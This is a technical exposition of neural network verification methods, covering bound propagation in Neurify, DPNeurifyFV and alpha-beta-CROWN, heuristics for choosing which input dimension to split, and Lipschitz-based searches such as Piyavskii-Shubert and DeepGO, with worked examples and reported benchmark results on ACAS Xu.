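On the toy network, Neurify's relaxation proves the property on the whole box, while ReluVal's rules need the box split into quarters. Let s = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −4 and 4. The upper lines for the two neurons are ½(s + 4) and ½(−s + 4). They sum to 4 because s cancels, so f ≥ 5 − 4 = 1. This is the same answer the triangle gives, but it doesn't require solving a linear program. According to Wang and colleagues, Neurify's relaxation cuts overestimation by 59.64% more on average than ReluVal's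 symbolic intervals do.

Neurify has better bounds than ReluVal, and it also introduced a refinement that splits neurons instead of inputs, which Wang and colleagues call directed constraint refinement. Neurify picks the unstable neuron whose value has the largest estimated effect on the output and splits it into an active and an inactive case. Neither case is a box, so Neurify passes each to a linear programming solver together with the relaxed network and the negated property. If the solver finds no solution in either case, the property holds. If it finds one, Neurify runs the real network on that input to check whether it is a true counterexample, and if it isn't, splits another neuron.

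Neurify differs from ReluVal in both its bounds and its splits, so its average speedup of 20× over ReluVal on ACAS Xu cannot be credited to either one alone. Neurify still bisects the input for changes in an image's brightness or contrast, where only one quantity varies.

### Fresh variables

Parallel lines reduce the error at each neuron, but they don't stop the errors from combining badly in later layers. Suppose a neuron computes d = max(x, 0) with x between −1 and 1, the next layer computes 2d + 1 and d + 1, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Both later neurons are active, so the output is d, with a true range of [0, 1].

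Neurify's relaxation puts d between ½x and ½(x + 1). The upper expression for 2d + 1 is then x + 2, and the lower expression for d + 1 is ½x + 1. Subtracting them bounds (2d + 1) − (d + 1) above by ½x + 1, which can reach 1.5. The dependency problem of 2x − x recurs here one layer deeper, because the bound uses d's upper line for one term and its lower line for the other, although d can have only one value.

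*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) addresses this in DPNeurifyFV, a verifier that bisects inputs despite its name. DPNeurifyFV treats some unstable neurons as if they were new inputs. It gives such a neuron a fresh variable v, stores the neuron's upper and lower lines, and passes v to the next layer. In the example, that layer becomes 2v + 1 and v + 1, and the output is v. The verifier then substitutes the stored lines. In an upper bound, it uses the upper line where v has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative. This gives an upper limit of 1, which is exact, and improves the lower limit from −1 to −½.

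The technique comes from an earlier tool, NeuroDiff, and can make bounds worse. Each fresh variable replaces the terms in earlier variables, so those terms can no longer cancel, and it also lengthens the expressions. NeuroDiff introduces its variables in the earliest possible layers. When Kern and colleagues tried this on one ACAS Xu network, adding variables improved the bound at first but then made it much worse. DPNeurifyFV therefore allows fresh variables for at most half of the neurons in a layer that are not inactive, and for at most 20 in the whole network. It prioritizes unstable neurons with wide ranges.

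For each unstable neuron, DPNeurifyFV also chooses the lower line, either 0 or z, that leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. As a result, its bounds are no longer inclusion isotonic. After a cut, a neuron's lower line may switch or a different set of neurons may get fresh variables, so the bound on one half can be looser than the bound on the whole box. Keeping the parent box's bounds wherever they are tighter, for hidden neurons as well as the output, fixes this.

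DPNeurifyFV looks for counterexamples at the corner of the box where the linear bound comes closest to violating the property, or violates it most, rather than at the midpoint. This takes no extra computation, because the verifier already has to find that corner to compute the bound.

Kern and colleagues tested the tool on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using one thread and a 60-second limit for each of the 180 instances. The times below cover the solved instances.

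| Version of DPNeurifyFV | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 133 | 45 | 2 | 52.7 |
| Midpoints instead of corners | 133 | 45 | 2 | 66.3 |
| NeuroDiff's rule for fresh variables | 133 | 45 | 2 | 76.4 |
| No fresh variables | 124 | 45 | 11 | 1,390.9 |

Fresh variables make by far the largest difference. Testing corners roughly halves the time spent on false properties, from 25.8 to 12.8 seconds, and hardly affects the proofs. For comparison, ZoPE, another tool that bisects inputs, solved 176 instances in 205.9 seconds. The verifier nnenum, which did best on ACAS Xu in the 2021 competition, solved 175 in 1,048.2 seconds, though Kern and colleagues restricted it to a single process.

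### Thousands of boxes at once

The CROWN family of verifiers, which includes α,β-CROWN, avoids the same error by working backward. In the example above, backward substitution starts from the output, combines the two later neurons into 2d − d = d, and only then replaces d with a line. Each neuron thus has a single coefficient when the verifier chooses between its upper and lower lines. Fresh variables need only one forward pass, but backward substitution needs a separate backward pass for each layer's intermediate bounds, so, as Kern and colleagues point out, the work grows quadratically with the number of layers.

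Graphics processors have made the extra work practical. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one backward pass to that needed for a gradient, and α,β-CROWN runs the pass on a batch of boxes together. All the boxes share the network's weights and differ only in their input limits and relaxation lines, so the processor can carry out each step for the entire batch at once. The unproved boxes are kept on a common stack, and the next batch can come from any branch of the tree, so ReluVal's rebalancing is no longer needed.

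α,β-CROWN can get more out of each bound as well. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a version of the loop that passes a box's linear bound on to both halves and uses it to shrink them. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 2 and the verifier has proved that f ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1. The property already holds wherever x₁ + x₂ is above 1. Every remaining input has x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, so the verifier can shrink the box to a quarter of its area without another cut. The developers write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the procedure can greatly reduce the number of subproblems.

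Batching alone does not favor bisection. Akinwande and colleagues note that bound propagation runs in parallel across subproblems whether the verifier creates them by splitting the input or by fixing a neuron's state.

The move to graphics processors has also weakened the protection against rounding errors that ReluVal had. In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot pointed out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyTorch, the library used by the graphics processor version of the verifier PyRAT, gives no control over the direction of rounding. They ran several verifiers on nine small competition problems with the initial search for counterexamples switched off. α,β-CROWN and the graphics processor version of PyRAT each reported proofs on two problems for which other tools found counterexamples. Tsao and Talbot attribute such errors to rounding, though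 a test this small cannot rule out other bugs. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers on this benchmark with its usual settings.

Sound rounding was slow in the same test. PyRAT rounds outward when it runs on a CPU, and in that mode it settled only one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot built their own solver, JET, to round outward on a GPU. Like ReluVal, JET bisects inputs and tests midpoints, but it bounds each neuron with plain intervals. It gave no wrong answers and settled two problems, both by finding counterexamples.

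## Choosing which input dimension to cut

Every cut replaces one box with two. If the bounds don't get tighter, the cut doubles the work for no benefit, so the choice of input matters. It also has to be quick to compute, because the verifier repeats it for every box it fails to prove. Most rules give each input k a score and cut the input with the highest one. Below, wₖ is the box's width in input k, and n is the number of inputs.

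### The longest edge

The simplest score is the width wₖ. Skelboe's algorithm cuts the longest edge, and so does BaB, the simplest of the verifiers that Bunel and colleagues built. Li and colleagues list the same rule for α,β-CROWN as "naive branching". The scores take n subtractions to compute and don't depend on the network.

Always cutting the longest edge does guarantee that the bounds converge, because the verifier eventually cuts every input dimension and all the boxes shrink toward points.

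Cutting the longest edge has the weakness that widths depend on units. The box for ACAS Xu property 3 is 300 feet wide in distance and 220 and 240 feet per second wide in the two speeds, so distance is the longest edge in these units. But 300 feet is only about 0.5% of the full range of distances, while each speed covers 20% of its range. If widths are measured as shares of the full range, a speed is cut first. The ACAS Xu networks take rescaled inputs, so a verifier would normally compare something close to these shares. Even then, two inputs that cover equal shares of their ranges may affect the output by different amounts.

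### Smear and gradient intervals

Smear takes the network into account by multiplying the width by the steepest possible slope:

sₖ = max |Gₖ| · wₖ

Here Gₖ is an interval containing every value that the output's derivative with respect to input k takes in the box. Units no longer matter, because measuring distance in miles instead of feet makes the width 5,280 times smaller and the derivative 5,280 times larger. Wang and colleagues took the formula from interval analysis, where Kearfott and Novoa used it in INTBIS, a 1990 program that solves equations by bisection and interval Newton steps.

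Dietmar Ratz and Tibor Csendes later compared rules closely related to smear in global optimization. Hansen's rule uses the width of the derivative interval instead of its largest absolute value, so the score is (max Gₖ − min Gₖ) · wₖ. Ratz's own rule scores an input by the width of its term in the centred form, Gₖ · (Xₖ − cₖ). If cₖ is the midpoint, this term runs from −½ max |Gₖ| · wₖ to +½ max |Gₖ| · wₖ, so its width equals the smear. They also tested the longest-edge rule and a variant that divides each input's width by the smallest absolute value in its interval, unless that interval contains zero.

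ReluVal uses smear under the name influence analysis and gets all the intervals Gₖ from one backward pass:

1. While computing the bounds, record a slope interval for each neuron: [0, 0] if it is inactive, [1, 1] if it is active and [0, 1] if it is unstable.
2. Start with the weights of the output layer.
3. Multiply each neuron's entry by its slope interval.
4. Multiply the result by the weights leading into that layer, using interval arithmetic. This gives one interval for each value in the previous layer.
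5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the pass reaches the inputs.

On the toy network f(x) = 5 − |x₁ + x₂|, both output weights are −1 and both neurons are unstable, so step 3 gives [−1, 0] for each. x₁ enters the first neuron with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, so step 4 gives G₁ = [−1, 0] + [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The box is 4 wide, so the smear of x₁ is 4. By symmetry, x₂ has the same smear, and the two cuts are equally good.

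The pass uses each weight once, so it takes about as much computation as one round of interval bounds, however many inputs there are. But it can overestimate the derivative's range because it treats the neurons' slopes as independent, which is another case of the dependency problem. Suppose two neurons both receive x, with x between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output and its derivative are always 0, but the pass subtracts the neurons' slope ranges and gets [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

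Wang and colleagues' pseudo-code differs from their formula by multiplying the width by the upper limit of Gₖ instead of its largest absolute value. Suppose two inputs have width 1, one with derivatives in [−10, 1] and the other with a constant derivative of 2. Smear scores them 10 and 2 and selects the first, while the pseudo-code scores them 1 and 2 and selects the second. Flipping the sign of the output gives an equivalent problem, but the pseudo-code then selects the first. The error matters less for an input whose derivative is always negative, because ReluVal's monotonicity test already handles it. The paper's text uses the absolute value, so the pseudo-code may just contain a slip.

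Wang and colleagues compared influence analysis with cutting the inputs in a fixed sequence. Influence analysis reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%. Because the number of boxes grows exponentially with depth, even this modest reduction in depth can save a lot of time. The baseline is weak, however, because a fixed sequence ignores both the widths and the network, so the comparison does not show whether smear beats cutting the longest edge.

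### Variation is not looseness

Smear finds the input that can change the output most. But a good cut should reduce the error of the bounding method, and that can mean cutting a different input.

ReluVal's steering network gives an example of each. Both hidden neurons are active on the two boxes below, so the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, with derivative 1 in x and 2 in y. The table shows the results of naive interval arithmetic after one cut.

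| Box | Input cut | Its smear | Output on each half | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x in [4, 6], y in [1, 5] | x | 2 | [1, 20] and [2, 21] | [1, 21] |
| x in [4, 6], y in [1, 5] | y | 8 | [2, 16] and [6, 20] | [2, 20] |
| x in [0, 4], y in [0, 2.5] | x | 4 | [−4.5, 11.5] and [−2.5, 13.5] | [−4.5, 13.5] |
| x in [0, 4], y in [0, 2.5] | y | 5 | [−5.25, 11.75] and [−2.75, 14.25] | [−5.25, 14.25] |

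Smear selects y both times. This is the right choice on the first box, because only the cut along y proves that the output is at most 20. On the second box, the cut along x gives tighter lower and upper bounds, and only that cut would prove that the output is at most 14.

We can work out why. For each input, let P be the total weight with which it raises the output, summed over all paths through the network, and let N be the total weight with which it lowers the output. For x, P = 2 and N = 1. For y, P = 3 and N = 1. The true derivative is P − N, so the input contributes |P − N| · w to the width of the output's range. Naive intervals cannot cancel the two weights and contribute (P + N) · w instead. The difference is

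excess = 2 · min(P, N) · w,

and cutting the input in half removes half of it. Since min(P, N) is 1 for both inputs here, the better cut is always along the longer edge. These formulas hold as long as every neuron is active.

On these boxes, smear measures how unequal the two halves are, since their upper limits differ by half the smear. On the second box, that difference is 2 for the cut along x and 2.5 for the cut along y. An unequal cut can be useful because the verifier may be able to finish the easier half immediately. The more unequal y cut doesn't help here, because even its easier half has a higher upper limit (11.75) than the easier half of the x cut (11.5).

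With naive intervals, smear can even make a proof impossible. Suppose two hidden neurons receive x + y and x, and the output is the first minus the second. Let x lie in [0, 4] and y in [1, 2]. The output equals y, so it is always positive, but naive intervals give a lower limit of 1 − 4 = −3. The derivative in x is 0, so a verifier using smear cuts y every time, and the lowest box keeps its limit of −3 however thin it gets. Cutting x into eight equal parts raises the limit to ½ and completes the proof. ReluVal avoids this problem because its monotonicity test would fix x at an endpoint, and its symbolic bounds are exact here anyway. Other verifiers could avoid it by cutting the longest edge every few levels.

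The right cut therefore depends on the bounding method as well as the network. On both boxes in the table, symbolic intervals are exact, so no cut can improve them. Hansen's rule scores both inputs 0 on these boxes because the derivatives are constant. Those scores are correct for symbolic intervals but don't help choose a cut for naive intervals.

### Trying every cut

A verifier can also measure the looseness directly, by trying each cut and seeing what happens to the bound. Bunel and colleagues do this in BaBSB. For each input k, BaBSB cuts the box in half, estimates a lower bound on f for each half, and records the lower of the two. It then makes the cut for which this number is highest:

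k = arg max min(lower bound on first half, lower bound on second half).

The estimates come from a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which combines backward substitution with the same parallel lines as Neurify. BaBSB uses them only to choose which dimension to cut, then bounds both halves again with linear programs.

Scoring each cut by the lower of its two bounds favors balanced cuts. Suppose one cut gives bounds of −1 and −1, and another gives −2 and 3. BaBSB chooses the first, although the second proves the property on half the box and leaves only one subproblem. Bunel and colleagues mention the higher bound and the product of the two as alternatives. Using the higher bound would select the second cut, but it could also select cuts that leave the difficult half as difficult as before.

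Each decision needs 2n estimates for a network with n inputs, and each estimate takes one backward pass once the intermediate bounds are known. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so it needs ten estimates, and an image with 784 pixels would need 1,568. Bunel and colleagues warn that the rule takes too much computation for problems with many inputs.

On 20 of the ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. The two verifiers differ only in how they choose the input to cut, so the reduction comes from BaBSB's rule. The rule's ten extra estimates did not noticeably slow the search, because linear programs take up most of the time in both verifiers. The average time per subproblem was 1.81 seconds for BaBSB and 2.11 for BaB. With a faster bounding method, the estimates would take up a larger share of the time. Bunel and colleagues also compared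 the rule only with cutting the longest edge, and did not test a version of BaB that uses smear.

### Shadow prices

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, criticize smear because its bound on the derivative may be very loose. Even when the bound is tight, the network may reach it only in a tiny part of the box. All the error in their linear-programming bounds comes from the triangle relaxations of unstable neurons, so they argue that the choice of cut should depend on those neurons.

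A small example supports them. Take

f(p, q) = 3p + max(q, 0), with p in [0, 1] and q in [−1, 1].

The smear is 3 for p and 2 for q, so the smear rule selects p. But f is linear in p, and the only error comes from the neuron that receives q. With Neurify's relaxation, the lower line for this neuron is ½q, and the lower bound on f is −½, while the true minimum is 0. After a cut along p, the bound on the left half is still −½. After a cut along q, the neuron is stable in both halves and the bound is exactly 0. BaBSB would choose q here because it would compare these two bounds. The smear rule makes one unhelpful cut along p, which reduces the smear of p on the remaining half to 1.5, so the verifier then cuts along q.

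Rubies-Royo and colleagues estimate the effect of a cut from the linear programs that they already solve to get the limits l and u on each neuron. Along with its answer, a linear programming solver returns a number for each constraint, called a dual variable. Here, that number is the rate at which the answer would change if the constraint moved. The sides of the box are among the constraints, so their dual variables show how fast l and u would tighten if a side moved inward.

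For a neuron in the first layer, the rate at which u changes with an input's limit is the size of that input's weight. If the neuron receives 2x + 3y, lowering the upper limit on x by 1 lowers u by 2, and doing the same for y lowers u by 3. In deeper layers, the constraints also contain the limits from earlier layers, which themselves depend on the box, so Rubies-Royo and colleagues have to carry the rates forward layer by layer. Only a verifier that already solves linear programs gets the dual variables with almost no extra computation. The rates are also exact only for small changes to the limits, so they only approximate the effect of halving a box.

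On ACAS Xu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues report that their method needs considerably fewer boxes and much less time than smear, the existing gradient-based approach. Smear therefore seems a weak standard, at least for a verifier whose bounds are already as tight as linear programming allows.

### Scores from the linear bound

Backward substitution gives α,β-CROWN a linear lower bound on f:

f(x) ≥ c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + d.

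The "smart branching" rule, as Li and colleagues describe it, cuts the input with the largest |cₖ| · wₖ, where cₖ is the coefficient of input k and wₖ is the width of its range. The verifier already has the coefficients, so each decision takes n multiplications for n inputs.

The score resembles smear, but uses the slope of the bound instead of the steepest possible slope of the network. This avoids one of smear's faults, because a steep slope in a tiny corner of the box no longer decides the choice. But the score still measures how much the bound varies along each dimension. If the coefficients did not change after a cut, the half containing the corner where the linear function is lowest would keep its old bound, and the other half's bound would rise by ½|cₖ| · wₖ. Any improvement in the worse half must therefore come from tighter relaxations, which the score does not predict. For Neurify's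 bound in the example above, 3p + ½q, the score is 3 for p and 1 for q, so it wrongly favors p, as smear does.

Li and colleagues say they often prefer this rule to cutting the longest edge, but that it does not always help. The rule is partly justified because wide inputs with large coefficients usually also feed the unstable neurons, so cutting them tends to narrow those neurons' ranges. The example is unusual because it keeps the two inputs entirely separate.

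PyRAT, which comes from the French research organization CEA, offers a similar shortcut. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe how it can represent each value as a zonotope, which is a midpoint plus a sum of terms αⱼεⱼ, where every εⱼ lies between −1 and 1. Each input has its own ε, and its starting coefficient is half the width of the box. Slope and width are therefore already combined by the time the calculation reaches the output. Each unstable neuron adds another ε for its relaxation error. For the function 3p + max(q, 0), the result is

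1.75 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

where ε₁ belongs to p, ε₂ to q and ε₃ to the unstable neuron. The lowest value is −½, as before. The last term shows how much of the range is error, but not which input to cut to reduce it. In PyRAT's pseudo-code, the analysis returns values labeled α together with its verdict, and the choice of input depends only on them.

*ReCIPH* (Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic, 2022) also reuses symbolic relations from the analysis to find the inputs most likely to influence the output. It reports up to one or two orders of magnitude fewer subproblems than with simpler or gradient-based rules, without extra computation. The tests used two solvers and covered ACAS Xu, other networks and properties from industry, so the gains are not specific to one program. These figures are best cases, and an average would be more informative.

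Evidence from complete verifiers is harder to interpret. Kern and colleagues gave DPNeurifyFV a new rule for choosing which input dimension to cut, and they report that it speeds up the search "in combination with several other improvements", so the rule's own contribution is unclear.

### Where to cut, and into how many parts

ReluVal, BaB, BaBSB and α,β-CROWN all cut the chosen input at its midpoint, which is not always the best place. If q ranges over [−1, 3] in the example above, the midpoint is 1, and the neuron is still unstable on the left half, where the bound is −½. A cut at 0, where the neuron switches on, makes the bound exact on both parts.

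In a real network, cutting the box at one value of a single input rarely separates a neuron's active and inactive states. For example, a first-layer neuron that receives 2x + 3y − 6 switches along a slanted line, so no single value of x or y separates its two states throughout a large box. Other neurons switch along other lines. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) allows slanted cuts, but the resulting pieces are no longer boxes.

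Cutting at the midpoint also guarantees steady progress. After m cuts along an input of width w, its width in every piece is w/2ᵐ. A rule that always sliced off 1% of the width would need 69 cuts to halve the width of the larger piece. A verifier that chooses its own cut points therefore needs to keep them some minimum distance from the edges.

PyRAT can cut an input into any number of equal parts, set by a parameter k. Cutting an input into four parts at once always takes four bounds, not counting the one for the original box. Bisecting it, and then bisecting any half that fails, takes six bounds if both halves fail, four if one fails and two if neither does. So the four-way cut saves work only when both halves would fail. It also amounts to cutting the same input twice in a row, even if another input would have been a better choice for the second cut. On a graphics processor with spare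 capacity, the additional bounds may take hardly any more time.

A more drastic option is to bisect all n inputs at once, which turns one box into 2ⁿ, or 32 boxes for five inputs. This needs no rule for choosing a dimension, but it cuts unimportant inputs as often as important ones. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which analyzes ACAS Xu together with the motion of the aircraft, mentions this as the simple way to refine a set of starting states and suggests, as future work, cutting only the most influential variable.

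### Learned rules

All the scores above are hand-designed formulas, and Bunel and colleagues expect such formulas to fail when the type of problem changes. They point instead to a 2020 method by Lu and Kumar, which trains a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. Strong branching means trying every candidate split and keeping the best, much as BaBSB does with inputs. The trained network makes similar choices without trying every split, but training it takes a lot of computation.

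Lu and Kumar's method chooses neurons, and imitation is most useful for that choice. Trying both states of 300 unstable neurons would require computing 600 bounds per decision, whereas trying every cut of five inputs requires only ten. For a network with few inputs, a learned rule would be worth training only if it made better choices than BaBSB or took almost no time to run.

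## Searching input regions with Lipschitz bounds

The bounding methods described so far work through the network's layers again for every new box. A verifier can instead run the network at a few points and use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, to bound the output between them. This works with any number of neurons and nearly any activation function, but the proof depends on how accurate the constant is.

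### Lower bounds from function values

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f on a region if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two points, usually the Euclidean one. Suppose we evaluate f once, at the centre c of a box. The points farthest from c are the corners, at a distance of half the box's diagonal δ, so

f(x) ≥ f(c) − ½Lδ for every x in the box.

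The error is at most proportional to δ, which makes this a bounding method of order 1 in Scholz's sense, like naive interval arithmetic.

With a single input, values at both ends of an interval [a, b] also give a bound. Starting from a, f cannot fall faster than the line f(a) − L(x − a), and going left from b it cannot fall faster than f(b) − L(b − x). The two lines cross at

x* = (a + b)/2 + (f(a) − f(b))/(2L),

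and their height there is

z = (f(a) + f(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

Since f lies above both lines, it is at least z on the whole interval.

### The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm

Piyavskii and Shubert each published an algorithm in 1972 that repeats this calculation. It first evaluates f at both ends of the interval. It then repeatedly takes the piece with the lowest limit z, evaluates f at that piece's crossing point x*, and cuts the piece there. Substituting into the formula for z shows that both new pieces have the same limit, (z + f(x*))/2, which is halfway between the old limit and the value just found.

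Take a network with one input x between 0 and 4 and three hidden neurons, which receive x, x − 2 and x − 3:

f(x) = 3 − max(x, 0) + 3·max(x − 2, 0) − 4·max(x − 3, 0).

The output falls from 3 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, rises to 3 at x = 3, and falls to 1 again at x = 4. The steepest slope is 2, so the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is L = 2. The property to verify is f > 0.

| Point evaluated | f there | Limits on the new pieces | Lowest limit overall |
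|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 3 and 1 | [0, 4]: −2 | −2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | [0, 2.5]: 0; [2.5, 4]: 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | [0, 1.5]: 0.75; [1.5, 2.5]: 0.75 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 2 | [2.5, 3.5]: 1; [3.5, 4]: 1 | 0.75 |

Five evaluations complete the proof. We can also bound the number in advance. Let s be the slack, which here is the true minimum, 1. If a piece's lower bound is zero or less, its crossing point is at least s/L from both ends, because each line must fall from a height of at least s to zero or below. So the algorithm needs at most 1 + L(b − a)/s evaluations, which is 9 in this example.

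*Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii--Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) cites a proof that the algorithm is minimax optimal, so no other method has a better worst case over all functions with the same Lipschitz constant. With more than one input, each evaluated point contributes a cone instead of two lines, and finding the lowest point where the cones meet is itself a hard optimization problem. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, write that the running time after n evaluations is believed to grow as n to a power proportional to the number of inputs. Dividing the region into cells and bounding each from its centre reduces the overhead to about n log n. DeepGO avoids the cones by searching one input at a time, and ReachLipBnB avoids them by splitting boxes.

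### DeepGO's nested searches

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, built DeepGO around the identity

min f(x₁, x₂) = min over x₁ of φ(x₁), where φ(x₁) = min over x₂ of f(x₁, x₂).

The outer search runs the one-input algorithm on φ. Whenever it needs a value of φ, it fixes x₁ and runs a complete inner search over x₂. The same constant L works at both levels because moving x₁ by a distance t changes f by at most Lt for every x₂, and so changes the minimum over x₂ by at most Lt. Each additional input adds a level, so if every search takes 10 evaluations, two inputs take 100 and five take 100,000.

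An inner search stops at some tolerance, so the outer search works with slightly wrong values of φ. Ruan and colleagues prove that if the inner search is accurate to within ε₂ and the outer search stops when its bounds are ε₁ apart, the result is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the true minimum. With five nested searches, each with a tolerance of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.05. A verifier has to subtract the inner errors from the final lower bound before it can count the property as proved.

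Ruan and colleagues also claim that their problem is NP-complete in the number of varied inputs, whereas for solvers such as Reluplex it is NP-complete in the number of neurons. Their hardness proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a network with one input per logical variable, but the network also needs two neurons per variable and one per clause, so the proof does not separate growth in inputs from growth in neurons. Their argument that the problem is in NP is weaker still, because it relies on just one search per input, in sequence, which can miss the global minimum when the inputs interact. In practice, though, the size of the network affects only the time per evaluation and the constant L, while the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of varied inputs.

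Ruan and colleagues trained six networks, each with two inputs between 0 and 10, and computed the range of each network's output. They compared DeepGO with Reluplex and with SHERLOCK, a tool based on mixed-integer programming.

| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK (seconds) | Reluplex (seconds) | DeepGO (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 | 115 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 | 838 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 | timeout | 6.8 |
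| 1 | 500 | 7.6 | timeout | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 477.8 | timeout | 1.8 |
| 6 | 250 | 588.4 | timeout | 15.1 |

DeepGO ran on a laptop, while the other times come from SHERLOCK's developers, who used a 23-core workstation. However, Ruan and colleagues trained their own networks on the developers' data, so the tools may not have been tested on networks with the same weights. DeepGO's running time does not increase with the number of neurons, but it varies by a factor of almost 40, perhaps because some networks are steeper than others. On ACAS Xu, Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO took around 100 seconds, about the same as BaB.

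They also tested seven digit classifiers with up to 19 layers, including types of layer that Reluplex could not handle. Each test let 8 of an image's 196 pixels take any value. In one, the network's confidence that a digit was 0 started at 99.95% and could not fall below 74.36%, so no change to those pixels could alter the answer. With eight levels of nesting, even five evaluations per search would require 390,625 runs of the network for one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) names the number of perturbed dimensions as the method's main restriction.

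### Where the constant comes from

All of this assumes that L is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant, which is not known in advance. The table compares four ways of getting a constant for the one-input network above.

| Source of the constant | L on [0, 4] | Evaluations until the search reports f > 0 | Is it a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact steepest slope | 2 | 5 | yes |
| Interval bounds on the derivative | 5 | 9 | yes |
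| Product of layer norms | 8.83 | 17 | yes |
| Estimate from the first two values | 0.75 | 2 | no |

*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that certifying the exact global Euclidean Lipschitz constant is intractable, in parameterized complexity terms, even for very simple networks whose output is a convex function of the input. However, approximating the constant to a fixed accuracy is tractable when the network has few inputs.

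The product of the layer norms is the quickest valid constant to compute. A layer's norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so multiplying the norms gives a constant for the whole network. In the example, the first layer's norm is √3 and the second's is √26. The product is too large because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and that no ReLU switches off. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the product on image classifiers with its own valid constant for a small region around each image. On a small fully connected network, the product was 3,257, about 8 times the paper's constant. On a six-layer convolutional network, it was 365 million, about 348 times the paper's constant.

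A local constant only has to hold on one box, and any valid bound on the size of the gradient there will do. For example, ReluVal's backward pass gives a derivative between −5 and 2 on [0, 4], so L = 5. Local constants fall on smaller boxes as neurons become stable. On [0, 2], the second and third neurons are inactive, the derivative is exactly −1, and L = 1. If we cut at x = 2 and x = 3, every piece has an exact constant, and the four values f(0), f(2), f(3) and f(4) prove that the minimum is 1. But the verifier has to analyze the layers again for every box, which the method was supposed to avoid.

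Tight local constants take a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues tested an exact method based on mixed-integer programming on small networks. With 32 neurons per layer, it found the constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64, it timed out after 1,000 seconds, and its best bound, 102.64, was looser than the product of the layer norms, 33.02. *LipBaB* (2021) computes exact constants by branch and bound over input regions, so a verifier that used it would have to complete that search before starting its own search over input regions.

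An estimate of L can be too small. During the search, DeepGO can replace L with the steepest slope between neighboring evaluated points, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. In the example, the first two values give a slope of ½. With a factor of 1.5, L = 0.75, the limit on [0, 4] is 0.5, and the search reports success after two evaluations. That answer happens to be right, but on [0, 3] both endpoints have the value 3, so the estimate of L is 0 whatever the factor, and the search reports a minimum of 3 when the true minimum is 1.

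Ruan and colleagues argue that the update preserves convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the points fill the interval. But the search stops as soon as its two bounds agree, which can happen long before then. The same objection applies to every constant estimated from samples, including CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that CLEVER's tighter values do not yield a formal certificate, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also rules out estimated local constants for certification.

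A better estimator would not solve the problem, because after any finite number of evaluations the function could still have a narrow dip between the points. Only a Lipschitz constant L known beforehand rules this out. Bachoc and colleagues point out that, for this reason, even a constant function takes many evaluations to certify. One evaluation finds its minimum, but proving that minimum to within ε takes about (L/ε)ⁿ evaluations with n inputs. They also take their lower bound to suggest that no certified method can adapt to an unknown L.

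Even the product of layer norms can be too small if it is computed carelessly. The usual algorithm, power iteration, approaches a matrix's norm from below, so stopping early gives an invalid constant. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) also found a bug in one published certifier's implementation of power iteration. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which should leave the constant almost unchanged. The certifier then computed tiny constants and certified nearly all of 10,000 test images as robust, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. Their own certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. On a network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program.

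Rounding is another problem, because a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant. Arbitrarily close inputs can round to outputs a fixed distance apart. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates on ordinary trained networks, but only for perturbations of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. An attacker who can choose the weights can cause failures at larger perturbations. When Murray added a large constant inside a digit classifier and cancelled it in the last layer, 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had counterexamples within the standard radius. Murray proposes keeping the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and adding a separate bound on the rounding errors.

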